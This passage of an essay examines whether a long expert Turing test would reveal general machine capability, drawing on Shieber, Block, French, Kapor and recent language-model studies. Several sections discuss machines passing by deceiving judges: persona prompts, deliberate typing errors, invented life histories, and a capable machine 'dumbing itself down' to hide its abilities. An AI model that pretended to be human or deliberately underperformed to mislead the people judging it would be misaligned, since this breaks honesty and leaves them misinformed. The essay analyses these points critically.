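Shieber deals with this by borrowing the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which one party convinces another of something by answering unpredictable questions. Shieber's own example uses networks of points and lines, but the idea can also be illustrated with wine. If I claim that I can tell two wines apart, you can pour one of them in secret and ask me which it is. If I can't taste the difference, I might still guess correctly once, but I have less than one chance in a thousand of being right ten times in a row. This never strictly proves my claim, but your doubt shrinks quickly as I keep answering correctly.

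A judge's questions can work in the same way. If the judge draws them unpredictably from the whole range of possible questions and the machine answers nearly all of them well, it could probably have answered a large share of the others too. Storing answers to a large share of all possible conversations would take within a few orders of magnitude of the space needed to store them all, which is more space than exists. The machine must therefore be working out its answers in some more compact way.

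Shieber presents this as an analogy, not a mathematical proof. He answers Block's objection but does not show that every machine that passes the test is intelligent.

A published transcript is weaker evidence of a pass than it seems. The evidence depends on the questions having been unpredictable, and only the judge knows whether they were. A transcript looks just as impressive if the judge kept to subjects the machine was good at. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo". People outside the room therefore have to trust the judges and the committee.

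### What the extra hours are for

By these figures, a few minutes of open-ended questions are enough to rule out a complete table. A longer test is therefore justified only if the extra time serves another purpose.

Goostman got past some of its judges with scripts and evasions, without storing anything like every conversation. Block foresaw this. People in a long test misread questions, lose interest, chat by free association and complain about the test. A machine that had to do only as well as that might manage with a few small trees of stored conversation and some tricks like ELIZA's. Block thought ingenious engineers might cut the memory requirement enough for such a hybrid to match human conversation. More tricks would only postpone the explosion in size, but possibly until after the test had ended.

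Extra time makes this harder by giving the judge more questions. If each question and answer takes about 60 words, two hours leave room for 80 of them, against the four or five that Goostman faced. Suppose a machine can deal with only half of the questions a judge might ask, and that the judge accepts it as human if it deals with at least three quarters of those it gets. With four questions chosen at random, it succeeds 31% of the time. With 80, its chance is about one in 230,000. (Shieber gives a looser general bound of e^(−k/16) for k random samples, which is about one in 500 for 100 samples and one in 10²⁷ for 1,000.)

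A machine that fails one question in a hundred is much harder to catch. A judge would see at least one failure 4% of the time with four questions and 55% of the time with 80, so even in a two-hour interview the judge would often miss the problem.

These calculations treat the questions as independent, so they overestimate the judge's ability to expose the machine in some cases and underestimate it in others. Eighty questions about the weather reveal little more than four. But a good judge who finds a weakness keeps probing it, and may expose the machine much sooner than random questions would. A test lasting hours also lets the judge return to something the candidate said much earlier, and teach it something new and see whether it can use it. A longer test is useful only because it lets the judge make more kinds of demands.

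Harnad requires the machine to be indistinguishable from a person "to anyone and everyone, for a lifetime", and he dismisses fooling most people for a while as a party trick. This standard makes more sense as a description of the ability we want to detect than as the length of a test. A lifelong test is impractical, and Block observes that no human could pass a test lasting 500 years. Any actual test takes a sample of the ability, and two hours is a compromise between the size of the sample and the patience of the people involved.

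Not telling builders how long the test will last may have some benefit. McDermott notes that the table works only if the time limit is fixed and judges can't compare notes, since otherwise they might discover that the same table governs all their conversations. Scripts have the same weaknesses on a smaller scale. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions another option, which is to set no limit and let judges continue until they feel sure. The bet's fixed two hours are easier to administer, but they let a builder know in advance how long the tricks have to last.

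### Is there a cheaper way to pass?

A complete table of conversations takes more resources than any other way to pass, so ruling it out shows little about methods that need fewer. A terabyte could hold a one-bit entry for each plausible conversation of only about 43 characters, or seven words. Any machine that has got past its first couple of sentences must therefore have used methods that cover many conversations at once.

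Some people think that a compact, efficient program could pass the test only by using methods that amount to a mind. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) describes their reasoning in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. They argue that the explanation of how such a program did so much with so little would include representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds this interesting but is reluctant to endorse the further claim that the program would be conscious.

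But a compact program calls for the explanation Aaronson describes only if it also gives good answers. ELIZA fits into 200 lines of code, by Block's count, and can respond to anything. Changing the subject is also a very compact method, since it works equally well after any question. The argument therefore depends on judges being able to tell good answers from plausible ones.

Candidates can fake answers most easily on subjects where the judge can't check them. If the judge invents the rules of a small card game and asks for the best move, a reply that merely sounds right will probably be wrong, and the judge can check it. But a reply about a childhood holiday only has to sound right, and the bet lets every candidate invent a life history. A long conversation about memories and opinions could therefore be much less demanding than a short one full of new problems.

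Nobody has proved that general capability is the least computationally demanding way to answer the checkable questions, either. A proof would have to show that every program with less than some amount of memory or running time fails. Aaronson explains that complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory computations need, find it extremely hard to prove such minimums, even for well-defined mathematical problems. Passing a Turing test is not a well-defined mathematical problem. The fourth premise is therefore an unproven prediction about engineering, supported by the fact that every trick so far has failed against a judge who pressed hard.

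Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it, gives a reason to doubt that this record will continue. *The flawed Turing test*, an essay on an online forum, uses the law to argue that the first machine to pass will probably lack intelligence, because its builders will have optimised it for passing. A pass by a machine built for other purposes would be better evidence.

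The comparison with oral examinations also fails here. An examiner who hears a student defend one proof can infer a lot about what else the student can do, because the examiner has met many students and knows which skills go together. Skills may go together differently in a machine. It might handle the card game perfectly and be unable to do something that any person who could play the game would find easy. A judge's inferences about abilities the test didn't cover are therefore weaker for a machine than for a person.

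One recent experiment gives the argument some support. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play imitation games with one another. The judge, itself a language model, talked either to another copy of itself or to a different model instructed to imitate it, and had to say which. Nobody fixed the questions in advance, but the models' scores still ranked them consistently with standard benchmarks of ability. We would expect this if passing under unplanned questioning requires general capability, or at least something correlated with it.

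This evidence offers only modest support, because the nine models came from the same period and may have had similar strengths and weaknesses. A simple trick might not show up until someone built a system around it. The judges also relied partly on recognisable styles, although the pattern was fairly stable when the researchers told them to ignore style and ask substantive questions. Imitating a particular model is also a different task from imitating a person.

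Some easy ways to pass a Turing test are cheating. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. Each judge then talks to an intelligent human, and the program contributes nothing. The organisers can prevent this by letting the machine communicate only with its own judge.

### Will judges ask the hard questions?

The argument so far assumes a judge who wants to find the machine's limits. Dennett later distinguished "friendly conversation" from "aggressive probing", and Rapaport uses this to separate two kinds of test. In the friendly kind, an ordinary person chats with the machine and sees no reason to doubt it. In the aggressive kind, an AI expert tries to find what is missing. The argument from open-ended questions applies only to the aggressive kind, because the freedom to ask about anything tests a machine only if the judge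 uses it.

Rapaport suggests that aggressive judges are comparing the machine with an ideally intelligent human, who has most or all of the features that experts associate with intelligence. Few real people would do well by that standard. A three-party test helps with this problem because judges also see how a real person, the foil, performs.

A judge who knows the right questions may not ask them. The robotics expert, for example, spent Goostman's session on height and weight. Mitropolsky and colleagues found that their language-model judges asked about science and logic more often than human judges have in ordinary Turing tests. People seem to drift towards conversation, perhaps because it feels like the natural way to get to know someone, and it is hard to keep up an interrogation for two hours.

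An organiser could tell the judges which abilities they must probe and let them invent the questions on the day. This would be safer than giving them a list of hard questions, because if the list leaked, the builders could prepare for it and the second premise would fail.

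## The case that a machine without a body or a life will be found out

Kapor bet against the machine because he thought judges could always expose it by asking what it is like to be a person. In *Why I Think I Will Win*, he allows that a computer might get a perfect score on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, or win the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, since both depend on recalling facts. But he doubted that by 2029 a machine could match a person in an open conversation, where a judge can connect subjects through unusual analogies.

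Kapor's argument starts from four claims about people. They have bodies, which shape their lives in countless ways. They are closely tied to their surroundings, so perceiving and acting matter as much to experience as thinking does. Their emotions are at least as basic as their thoughts and limit what they can think. And they are conscious, so they can reflect on themselves and take part in what he hesitantly calls the spiritual. Kapor concludes that a computer can't have human experiences, because it has no body, sense organs, feelings or awareness, and that a smart judge can expose it by asking about them.

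The judge sees only text, so a machine that had never smelled smoke would escape detection if it could write whatever a person who had smelled smoke might write, whether or not the machine is conscious. The argument therefore also needs the premise that experience gives people some knowledge that affects what they type and that a machine can't get in any other way.

Kapor thinks people learn mainly through experience and add to it by reading. In his view, most of what they know about physical, perceptual and emotional life is tacit: they use it without having put it into words. Kurzweil expected machines to acquire much of their knowledge by reading scanned books, but they can't learn tacit knowledge that way if nobody has written it down.

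In *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*, Kurzweil called Kapor's essay a thorough statement of "the classic arguments". He agreed that people are embodied but expected machines to have bodies too, real and virtual. He also hoped to copy the brain's methods from detailed scans. Kapor thought this assumed too much, because the brain works closely with the body's hormones and nobody knew whether information processing was all that mattered in it.

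Developers trained today's language models on enormous amounts of text, and later on images, instead of taking either of Kurzweil's routes. This training is much closer to the book-scanning that Kapor said would fail, so we can test his claim about tacit knowledge fairly directly.

But to expose the machine this way, the judge needs questions that a person can answer easily and whose answers nobody has recorded. Knowledge that people can't express at all doesn't help a foil in a typed test, and people have probably written down whatever they often express.

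### French's rating games

The psychologist Robert French proposed questions of this kind twelve years before Kapor's essay. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) calls a question "subcognitive" if the answer reveals the unconscious associations between a person's ideas. People form these associations by living. Someone who has baked a lot of cakes associates breaking the eggs with setting the oven, in the right order and with a certain strength, without having learned the association as a fact.

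One way to detect associations is to time people's reactions. People recognise "butter" as a word faster just after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog", and French suggests that judges compare the candidates' reaction times with those of a sample of people. This would be hard to do in a chat window, where a machine can choose when its messages appear. His rating games suit a typed test better. The judge asks each candidate to rate things from 0 to 10, for example:

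- "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal
- "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, or as the surname of a glamorous film star
- dry leaves as hiding places
- grand pianos as wheelbarrows

Most people can answer these questions at once, though they might struggle to say why. French thinks "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a cereal because it reminds people of words like "ugly", "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" suits a teddy bear because it also reminds them of "snugly" and "cuddly". No definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide in piles of them, but people think of it as soon as they read the question, and French would rate the leaves about 4.

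Before the test, the judge puts 50 to 100 of these questions to a sample of people and averages their answers. During the test, the judge asks both candidates the same questions and picks as human the one whose answers are closer to the averages. Suppose the averages are 1 for the cereal, 8 for the teddy bear and 4 for the leaves. A candidate who answers 2, 7 and 5 is three points off in total, while one who answers 5, 5 and 1 is ten points off. A judge can do these sums on paper, so the method complies with the bet's ban on computer help.

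French expected any machine without human experience to lose this game. He recognised that the machine's builders could also run surveys and store the results, but people can invent endless new words and pairings. The same difficulty ruled out Block's table of conversations. French also thought organisers couldn't ban the questions, because a test of intelligence has to cover analogies and categories, which draw on the same associations.

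He even thought a typed conversation could reveal the shape of a candidate's body. Someone with eyes on their knees would experience cycling, wearing long trousers and walking down crowded corridors differently, and their associations would differ enough for a judge to notice. A decade later, French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, repeated that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as people do.

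### Answers from a search engine

Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried to refute this by answering some of French's questions with a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. To rate radios as musical instruments, Turney counted the pages where "radios" appeared within ten words of "musical instruments" and divided by the number of pages that mentioned radios. Turney did the same for banana peels and coconut shells, then rescaled the three results to run from 1 to 10. Banana peels got 1, radios 4 and coconut shells 10.

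For "Flugly", Turney searched for capitalised words beginning with "Flu". The name scored 1 for a Hollywood actress, 2 for an accountant in a W. C. Fields film and 10 for a teddy bear, the order French had said most people would choose.

Turney fixed the method for each question in advance and allowed only one attempt, but the evidence is thin. Five web pages account for the coconut shells' perfect score. The only page that linked a glamorous actress to a "Flu" word was about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board. Turney also relied on an informal survey to show that the answers seemed human, and a person had to turn every question into a search. The program would probably have failed if asked fifty of French's questions. Still, Turney showed that some of the associations French had in mind appear in what people write, even if nobody wrote down the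 answer.

### Colour without sight

People who have been blind from birth know about colour mainly from what others tell them, so studying them partly tests what language can teach. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. This goes against an idea dating back to the philosopher John Locke, that people born blind could learn only isolated facts about colour, such as that marigolds are yellow. *Consensus Paper*, a survey of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle.

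Blind people's knowledge of how things look has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most of the blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they didn't use colour when asked to sort the foods into groups.

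We can't apply these results directly to machines, because blind people have bodies, other senses and a lifetime of dealing with the objects under discussion. Language models have none of that, though they learn from far more text than any person could read.

### What models know about the senses

Early results for language models were surprisingly good. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of sensations are, such as two musical notes given as frequencies or two colours given as web colour codes. They measured the correlation between the models' ratings and people's, where 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

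The best model reached correlations of 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and 0.84 for colour. It did worse on consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and timbre, the quality that makes a flute sound different from a violin (0.42). People don't agree perfectly either. The correlation between two halves of the human sample was 0.95 for pitch and 0.63 for consonants, so GPT-4 did almost as well as could be expected on both. A map of GPT-4's colour ratings, with similar colours placed close together, reproduced the familiar colour wheel.

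This is poor evidence against Kapor, though. Physicists, musicians and designers have written a great deal about frequencies and colour codes, so the knowledge these tasks require is not tacit. GPT-4 often explained its pitch judgments in terms of octaves and ratios, which it could have learned from a music theory textbook.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models with thousands of people who had rated about 4,442 words for everyday concepts on 18 scales. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, had no direct connection with the senses or movement. Six concerned the senses, including sensations from inside the body, and five concerned movements of different body parts. For example, people rated how much they experience a flower by smelling it, or through actions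 of the torso.

The models matched people well on most of the first seven scales, with correlations above 0.5, but much less well on the senses and movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement may be weak because people write about their movements less often than about what they see, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Either explanation would fit Kapor's argument.

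*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports that larger models come closer to the human pattern on these ratings, although GPT-4 oddly gave a large share of words the maximum score for vision. A judge could notice this even without knowing the right answers.

The strongest recent evidence for Kapor is that models' associations with abstract words differ from people's when nobody tells the models which aspect of a concept to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 293 abstract nouns and asked for the first four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each. They sorted the answers into four groups: senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, and purely verbal associations. They then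 checked whether models and people used each group for the same words. The best model's average correlation with people was only 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. A second experiment with different words and categories gave almost the same result.

The same models did much better when they rated words on scales that the researchers had named for them, such as emotion or touch.

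| Task | Closest model to people | People compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of musical notes (Marjieh and colleagues) | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Similarity of consonants (Marjieh and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Rating 751 nouns on 14 named scales (Chlapanis and colleagues) | 0.76 | about 0.87 |
| Free associations to 293 abstract nouns (Chlapanis and colleagues) | 0.38 | about 0.97 |
| Free associations to 235 abstract words (Chlapanis and colleagues) | 0.37 | about 0.92 |

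The contrast resembles the blind participants' treatment of fruit. The models have much of the relevant knowledge and can report it when asked, but it doesn't shape their spontaneous answers the way it shapes people's. Larger models were closer to people in the rating task but not reliably closer in free association. Chlapanis and colleagues also found that the models' answers resembled one another's much more than they resembled people's. That would help an expert judge, who could practise on public models and learn what they have in common.

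Training may cause part of the difference. Developers usually train a model first to predict text and then to follow instructions. When the researchers compared two small models with versions trained only to predict text, those versions were somewhat closer to people. A company that wanted to win the bet might therefore do better with a model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

### Would pictures help?

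If the trouble is a lack of sensory experience, training on images ought to reduce it, and Xu and colleagues found some sign that it does. GPT-4, which learned from images as well as text, improved over the text-only GPT-3.5 mostly on the scales that people's ratings connect with vision. The strength of a scale's connection with vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. The figure was 26% for Google's Gemini compared with its text-only predecessor, PaLM.

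Marjieh and colleagues found no such pattern, since GPT-4's advantage over the older models was no larger for colour than for pitch. GPT-4 also matched people's colour judgments slightly less well when it saw the colours (0.77) than when it read their codes (0.84). *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4's ratings of how well 71 colours go with various concepts correlate strongly with people's, but GPT-4 could have learned these associations from either pictures or text.

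Chlapanis and colleagues compared two small text models with versions of the same size that also process images. The image versions matched people no better in free association and worse in the rating task. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training on images, because the paired models may differ in many other ways. But they provide little evidence that adding images to the training data is enough to close the gap.

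An easier method is to train the model on people's answers. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings of how strongly 2,358 English words relate to the senses and movement. On a test of 1,572 words, the correlation between the model and people on which words are similar rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.58 on the English words, so the model had learned something more general than a list of scores.

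This counts against French's view that, in practice, a machine could get these associations only by living as people do. The knowledge still came from people with bodies, but it reached the machine as a few thousand rows of numbers. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on sensory questions in a different format, though, its ratings improved only slightly. That is somewhat encouraging for judges, because a builder who prepares for rating games may not have prepared for a new game that the judge makes up on the day.

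### From thousands of ratings to one interview

Researchers can detect small differences by averaging over thousands of words and many people. The judge in a long expert test has only one foil, one machine and two hours with each. The main difficulty is that the foil is one person with peculiar tastes, who may also differ from the average. Time is less of a problem, because rating questions are short and a judge can send fifty in a single message.

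Suppose the foil's ratings typically differ from the average by 2 points on the ten-point scale and the machine's by 2.5. These are standard deviations, and I assume the differences are independent and normally distributed. A judge who picks the candidate with ratings closer to the average as the human will be right about 75% of the time with ten questions and 94% with fifty. Even this modest difference would expose the machine if the judge asked enough questions.

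Now suppose the machine has learned what people say on average and misses that average by only 1.5 points. With fifty questions, a judge using French's rule would pick the machine as the human about 98% of the time, because its answers would be closer to the average than an individual person's are.

Xu and colleagues checked whether, on 18 scales, a single run of a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. For GPT-4, they found no good evidence of lower agreement on 13 of the scales, including all seven that were not directly about the senses or movement. On nine scales, GPT-4 agreed with individuals more, on average, than they agreed with one another. Its clearest weakness was in judging how much people experience things by hearing. The three other models did much worse, and none matched people on any sensory or movement scale.

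A judge who knew all this could look for the candidate whose answers are suspiciously average. The builder could respond by adding random variation to the machine's answers, and the judge would then have to distinguish it from the variation that comes from living a particular life. Someone who grew up above a bakery, for example, might rate several smells unusually for related reasons. French's totals would not show this connection, but a judge could find it by asking about the odd answers.

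Free association may be more useful to judges than ratings. In the first experiment by Chlapanis and colleagues, about 32 of every 100 associations from people concerned feelings and inner states, compared with 23 and 16 for two of the small models. A judge could collect 100 associations by asking about 25 words. But a single foil may mention feelings much more or less often than average, and the 0.97 correlation is between groups of people, not individuals.

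The builder could also correct how often the machine mentions feelings overall by adding one line to its persona prompt, the instructions that give it a human character to play. Getting the machine to mention feelings in connection with the right words would be harder. When Chlapanis and colleagues strengthened a small model's internal signal for inner states, the model mentioned those states more often, but methods like this did not close the gap with people.

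### An invented life

Kapor's judge would probably ask about the subjects that seem most human, such as love, grief or the feeling of cold water, rather than how well a grand piano would work as a wheelbarrow. These are also the subjects people have written about most, in novels, memoirs and letters. A machine can put together a convincing first heartbreak from thousands of accounts, and the bet allows it to invent one. The human foil's true story may well be duller. Jones and Bergen had already found that people couldn't tell GPT-4 from a human in a short test.

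Tacit knowledge is more likely to concern things that nobody bothers to describe. The judge might ask candidates to rest their tongue behind their lower teeth, say "tulip" and describe what goes wrong. The foil can try it on the spot, and so can the judge, who then knows roughly what a truthful answer looks like. Inventing a childhood wouldn't help the machine answer, but it might still work out the answer from what it has read. In the study by Marjieh and colleagues, GPT-4 explained its judgments of consonants mostly by where and how the mouth forms them.

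French's questions are also hard to evade with a made-up biography, but a well-chosen character can excuse strange answers, such as someone who grew up abroad or who lost their sense of smell in an accident. French avoids the first excuse by assuming that the judge, the foil and the people in the sample share a culture, and that the machine must pose as a member of it. The bet's committee would have to impose the same condition for French's method to be of much use to judges.

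### What would failing these questions show?

French uses his questions to criticize the test, not to show that machines are stupid. He accepts that anything that passed would be intelligent, but objects that the test would reject almost everything else that is intelligent. He compares it to a test of flight devised by two philosophers on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. They certify a machine as able to fly only if they can't tell it apart from a real seagull on radar, so helicopters, jets and bats would all fail.

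Someone blind from birth might answer questions about how things look differently from the average sighted person, and a judge with a table of averages might take this as a sign of a machine. Nobody would conclude that the person was less intelligent. Turney disagreed with French about what computers could answer, but agreed that a machine could be intelligent and still fail the test.

French thinks intelligence requires some network of overlapping associations, because people use one whenever they see what two unlike situations have in common. But he sees no reason it has to be the human network. A machine with different associations might make analogies just as well as we do, and some of its analogies might be better.

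So it matters why a candidate's answer is unusual. A candidate that rates grand pianos 3 as wheelbarrows because they have castors and room under the lid has understood the question and is rating generously. If it rates them 9 because they are light and easy to steer, it is wrong about pianos, and a judge has some reason to doubt its grasp of ordinary objects. French's scoring counts both as distance from the average. Judges can tell them apart by asking for reasons, although a capable machine can invent a good reason after the fact.

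An organiser who cares about general capability should therefore ask judges to write down how they identified the machine. Under the bet, judges give only a label and a ranking, so a machine identified by its taste in teddy-bear names would lose just as one that couldn't follow a simple story would.

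## The case that passing shows resemblance to people and little else

The judge in a Turing test decides which candidate is human, not which is more capable. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, the judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human. French objected that the test excludes intelligent machines that are unlike us. Other critics go further and think that even a win is little evidence of a machine's ability, because judges respond to how human a candidate seems.

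### Impersonation as a skill

*Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) makes this case, starting with Turing's party game in which a man pretends to be a woman. Studies by Robin Lakoff had found that American women used more colour words than men, distinguishing crimson from scarlet where a man would usually say red. A good judge would know this and listen for it, so a good male player would also have to know it and mention the right colours at the right moments. He would say "crimson" because he had worked out that the judge expected it, while a woman would just be describing what she saw.

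A machine posing as a person is in the same position as the man who pretends to be a woman in Turing's original imitation game. It has to monitor the impression it makes, lie about its past and hide any talent people lack. In Hayes and Ford's view, the test rewards "an artificial con artist". One winner of the Loebner Prize sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford thought this was clever but a waste of effort for AI research, like gluing a beak onto an aeroplane.

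The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes a similar objection in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026). He writes that the Loebner contests showed that programs needed to simulate typing errors to fool judges, perhaps more than they needed to show intelligence. Hayes and Ford report only that a winner used this trick, not that it won because of it. Ng still values letting the judge ask anything, because it tests how general a candidate's knowledge is, and he keeps that freedom in his own proposed test, which is based on work tasks.

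Hayes and Ford also object to the test as an experiment. When a judge finds no difference between the machine and the person, there may be none, or the judge may have asked the wrong questions. To tell which, we need to know what questions would reveal a lack of intelligence, but Turing proposed the game so that we wouldn't have to settle what intelligence is.

Their complaint that the test can't measure partial success is weaker. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* makes it too, calling the test "all or nothing". A win rate does measure some progress, since it can rise from 20% to 40%, but it doesn't show developers what the machine still can't do.

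### Human as the judge imagines it

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that judges respond to something other than ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 36% when its instructions told it to convince the judge that it was human and gave it some background information. Its win rate was 73% with a persona prompt describing an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The model's knowledge and problem-solving ability were the same both times. The persona prompt doubled its win rate by changing how it presented itself.

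Bergen says in UC San Diego's article on these results, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, rather than by showing how much they knew. He concludes that the test "increasingly" measures "humanlikeness".

A win rate of 73% complicates that conclusion because it means GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the people it played against. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges compare each candidate with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave. A machine can match their idea of a person better than a real person does. Some judges picked ELIZA, a 1960s program, as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

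The judges' idea of a machine also changes over time. People once found ELIZA's conversation quite human, but Hayes and Ford report that by the time of the Loebner contests, the first hint of an ELIZA-like reply gave many programs away. A program could therefore pass one year and fail a few years later without any change in its abilities.

Jones and Bergen don't think GPT-4.5 passed through superficial tricks alone. They argue that such tricks can make a machine fail but aren't enough for it to pass, because in a three-party test it has to seem more human than about half of the people it's compared with. That seems right for a program that can't follow a conversation, since slang wouldn't help it for long. But the argument doesn't show how much more a machine needs to do than follow a conversation, and judges asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the games.

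### Two kinds of wrong verdict

The test can mislead us about general capability in two ways. A capable machine may fail because it is too fast, knows too much or has never learned to pretend to be human. A machine may also pass because it is good at impersonation, even though it lacks other important abilities.

To illustrate both errors, the table uses the standard of whether a program can give sensible answers on a wide range of subjects. This standard is lower than general capability, and it is easier to agree on which programs meet it.

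| | Judges tend to take it for a human | Judges tend to recognise it as a machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives sensible answers on many subjects** | GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt (win rate 73%) | GPT-4.5 without the persona (win rate 36%) |
| **Does not** | PC Therapist at the 1991 Loebner contest (five of ten judges marked it human) | ELIZA in Jones and Bergen's study (win rate 23%) |

An accurate test would put every program in the top-left or bottom-right cell. Changing the prompt moved GPT-4.5 from one top cell to the other. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did even worse without a persona, with a win rate of 21%. That was about the same as ELIZA's, though GPT-4o could answer far more questions.

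The clearest case of a capable candidate losing is that of Cynthia Clay, a human foil in the 1991 Loebner competition whose topic was Shakespeare. Shieber reports that three of the ten judges took her for a computer, and that at least one thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

PC Therapist, which passed off its non sequiturs as whimsy, shows the opposite error. Shieber calls this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after PARRY, a program that Kenneth Colby wrote to simulate a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients could tell which were which no better than chance. Paranoid patients often give irrelevant replies, so the program's mistakes looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum mocked the result by announcing a simulation of a patient who never responds, which anyone could run on a typewriter unconnected to a computer.

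### Would a longer test expose the tricks?

Defenders of the long expert test can reply that all these programs faced easy tests. The 1991 judges were members of the public with no special knowledge of computers, and they had about seven minutes with each candidate. Shieber says it was widely recognised that computer experts could easily have picked out the programs. A trick that fools a casual judge for a few minutes should fail when an expert has hours to look for it.

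The later history of the Loebner Prize gives this reply some support. Hutchens (1996) wrote *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* as a contestant, and called his own entries "glorious hacks". The judges in the 1995 contest all worked in the computer industry, most as journalists, and they could talk about anything, ask trick questions and type gibberish. The programs did considerably worse than in earlier years.

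Thomas Whalen, whose program had won in 1994, gave it the character of a cleaner who hardly read and worked nights, to give it an excuse for knowing nothing about books or prime-time television. It tried to interest judges in a prepared story about trouble with its boss. In the transcripts, this worked fairly well while a judge asked about the job, but when the judge objected to its bad language, the program could only reply "Huh?" and "Beats me". PC Therapist did no better when a judge asked who Muddy Waters was, replying that people who drink only water and walk everywhere will live longer than they want to.

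Hutchens gives no scores, and the contest changed its topics and judges at the same time, so we can't tell which change mattered more. But a long expert test would include both changes. PARRY's success isn't much of a counterexample, because the psychiatrists were experts on paranoia rather than computer programs, and they couldn't question the patients themselves. A judge who could keep returning to the same subject would have had a better chance of finding PARRY's limits.

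The reply therefore answers well the worry that a machine will pass without the abilities a judge can test by typing. It doesn't address abilities that never come up in the conversation, or a capable machine that fails because judges can tell it isn't enough like a person.

### Too fast and too well informed

Kurzweil, who bet that a machine would pass, accepts that a capable machine would have to perform below its ability in order to pass. In an interview in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), he describes a friend who spent four days comparing two books and then gave the task to a language model. The model took 40 seconds, and she thought it did a better job. If a candidate could do that with every human skill, Kurzweil says, we would know it was a computer, "so it has to dumb itself down".

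A machine's speed is easy to hide, and Jones and Bergen did it by delaying each model's messages according to their length. Hiding knowledge is harder, because the machine has to judge what its character would plausibly know. If it says early on that it never studied chemistry, it can't correct the judge about reaction rates an hour later. Among the reasons judges gave in their study, a candidate's lack of knowledge was one of the most reliable signs that it was human.

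A long test is as good at exposing too much ability as too little, because more time gives the machine more opportunities to slip either way. If a machine shows knowledge its character couldn't have in one answer out of a hundred, the judge has the same chance of seeing a slip as with a machine that gives a stupid answer equally often.

One could reasonably object to counting these failures as errors of the test, because people can pretend to be someone else, and perhaps a machine with the full range of human abilities should be able to as well. Even without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 was instructed to pass as human, and it did badly. Bergen suggests that the models can appear humanlike but are less able to "figure out what it would take". That is a real weakness, which a more capable machine might not have.

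A machine that fails to pass as a person is weak at one skill, imitation. Most people would struggle to pass as a member of another profession for two hours, but we wouldn't conclude that they were bad at their own jobs. A machine may also fail because it isn't imitating a person at all. Jones and Bergen point out that a language model with no instructions would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. A developer might well want its model to admit this.

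Developers also have little commercial reason to make machines imitate people. Hayes and Ford argue that the most useful programs are often useful because they are not like people, and that a truly humanlike one would be "nearly useless". This now looks too strong, given how many people use chatbots for company, but a research assistant would be less useful if it took four days, as a person might, over a job it could do in 40 seconds. French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, similarly argues that computers should interact with people instead of imitating them. If developers agree, they may not train the most capable machines to pass.

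### Choosing between two correct answers

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can recognise a machine when its answers are as good as a person's. They gave people and OpenAI models eight short stories involving themes such as deception, irony or misunderstanding, each followed by a question about a character's thoughts or behaviour. They kept only fully correct answers and paired each model-written answer with a person's. They showed one pair to each of 3,824 people, asking some to find the AI's answer and others to find the human's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as judges.

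The table gives each group's sensitivity, a measure of how well judges can tell the answers apart. Zero means the judges did no better than guessing, and a negative score means they chose wrongly more often than not.

| Judge | Task | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Find the AI | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People | Find the human | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The model that wrote the AI answers | Find the AI | 0.79 | 2.09 |
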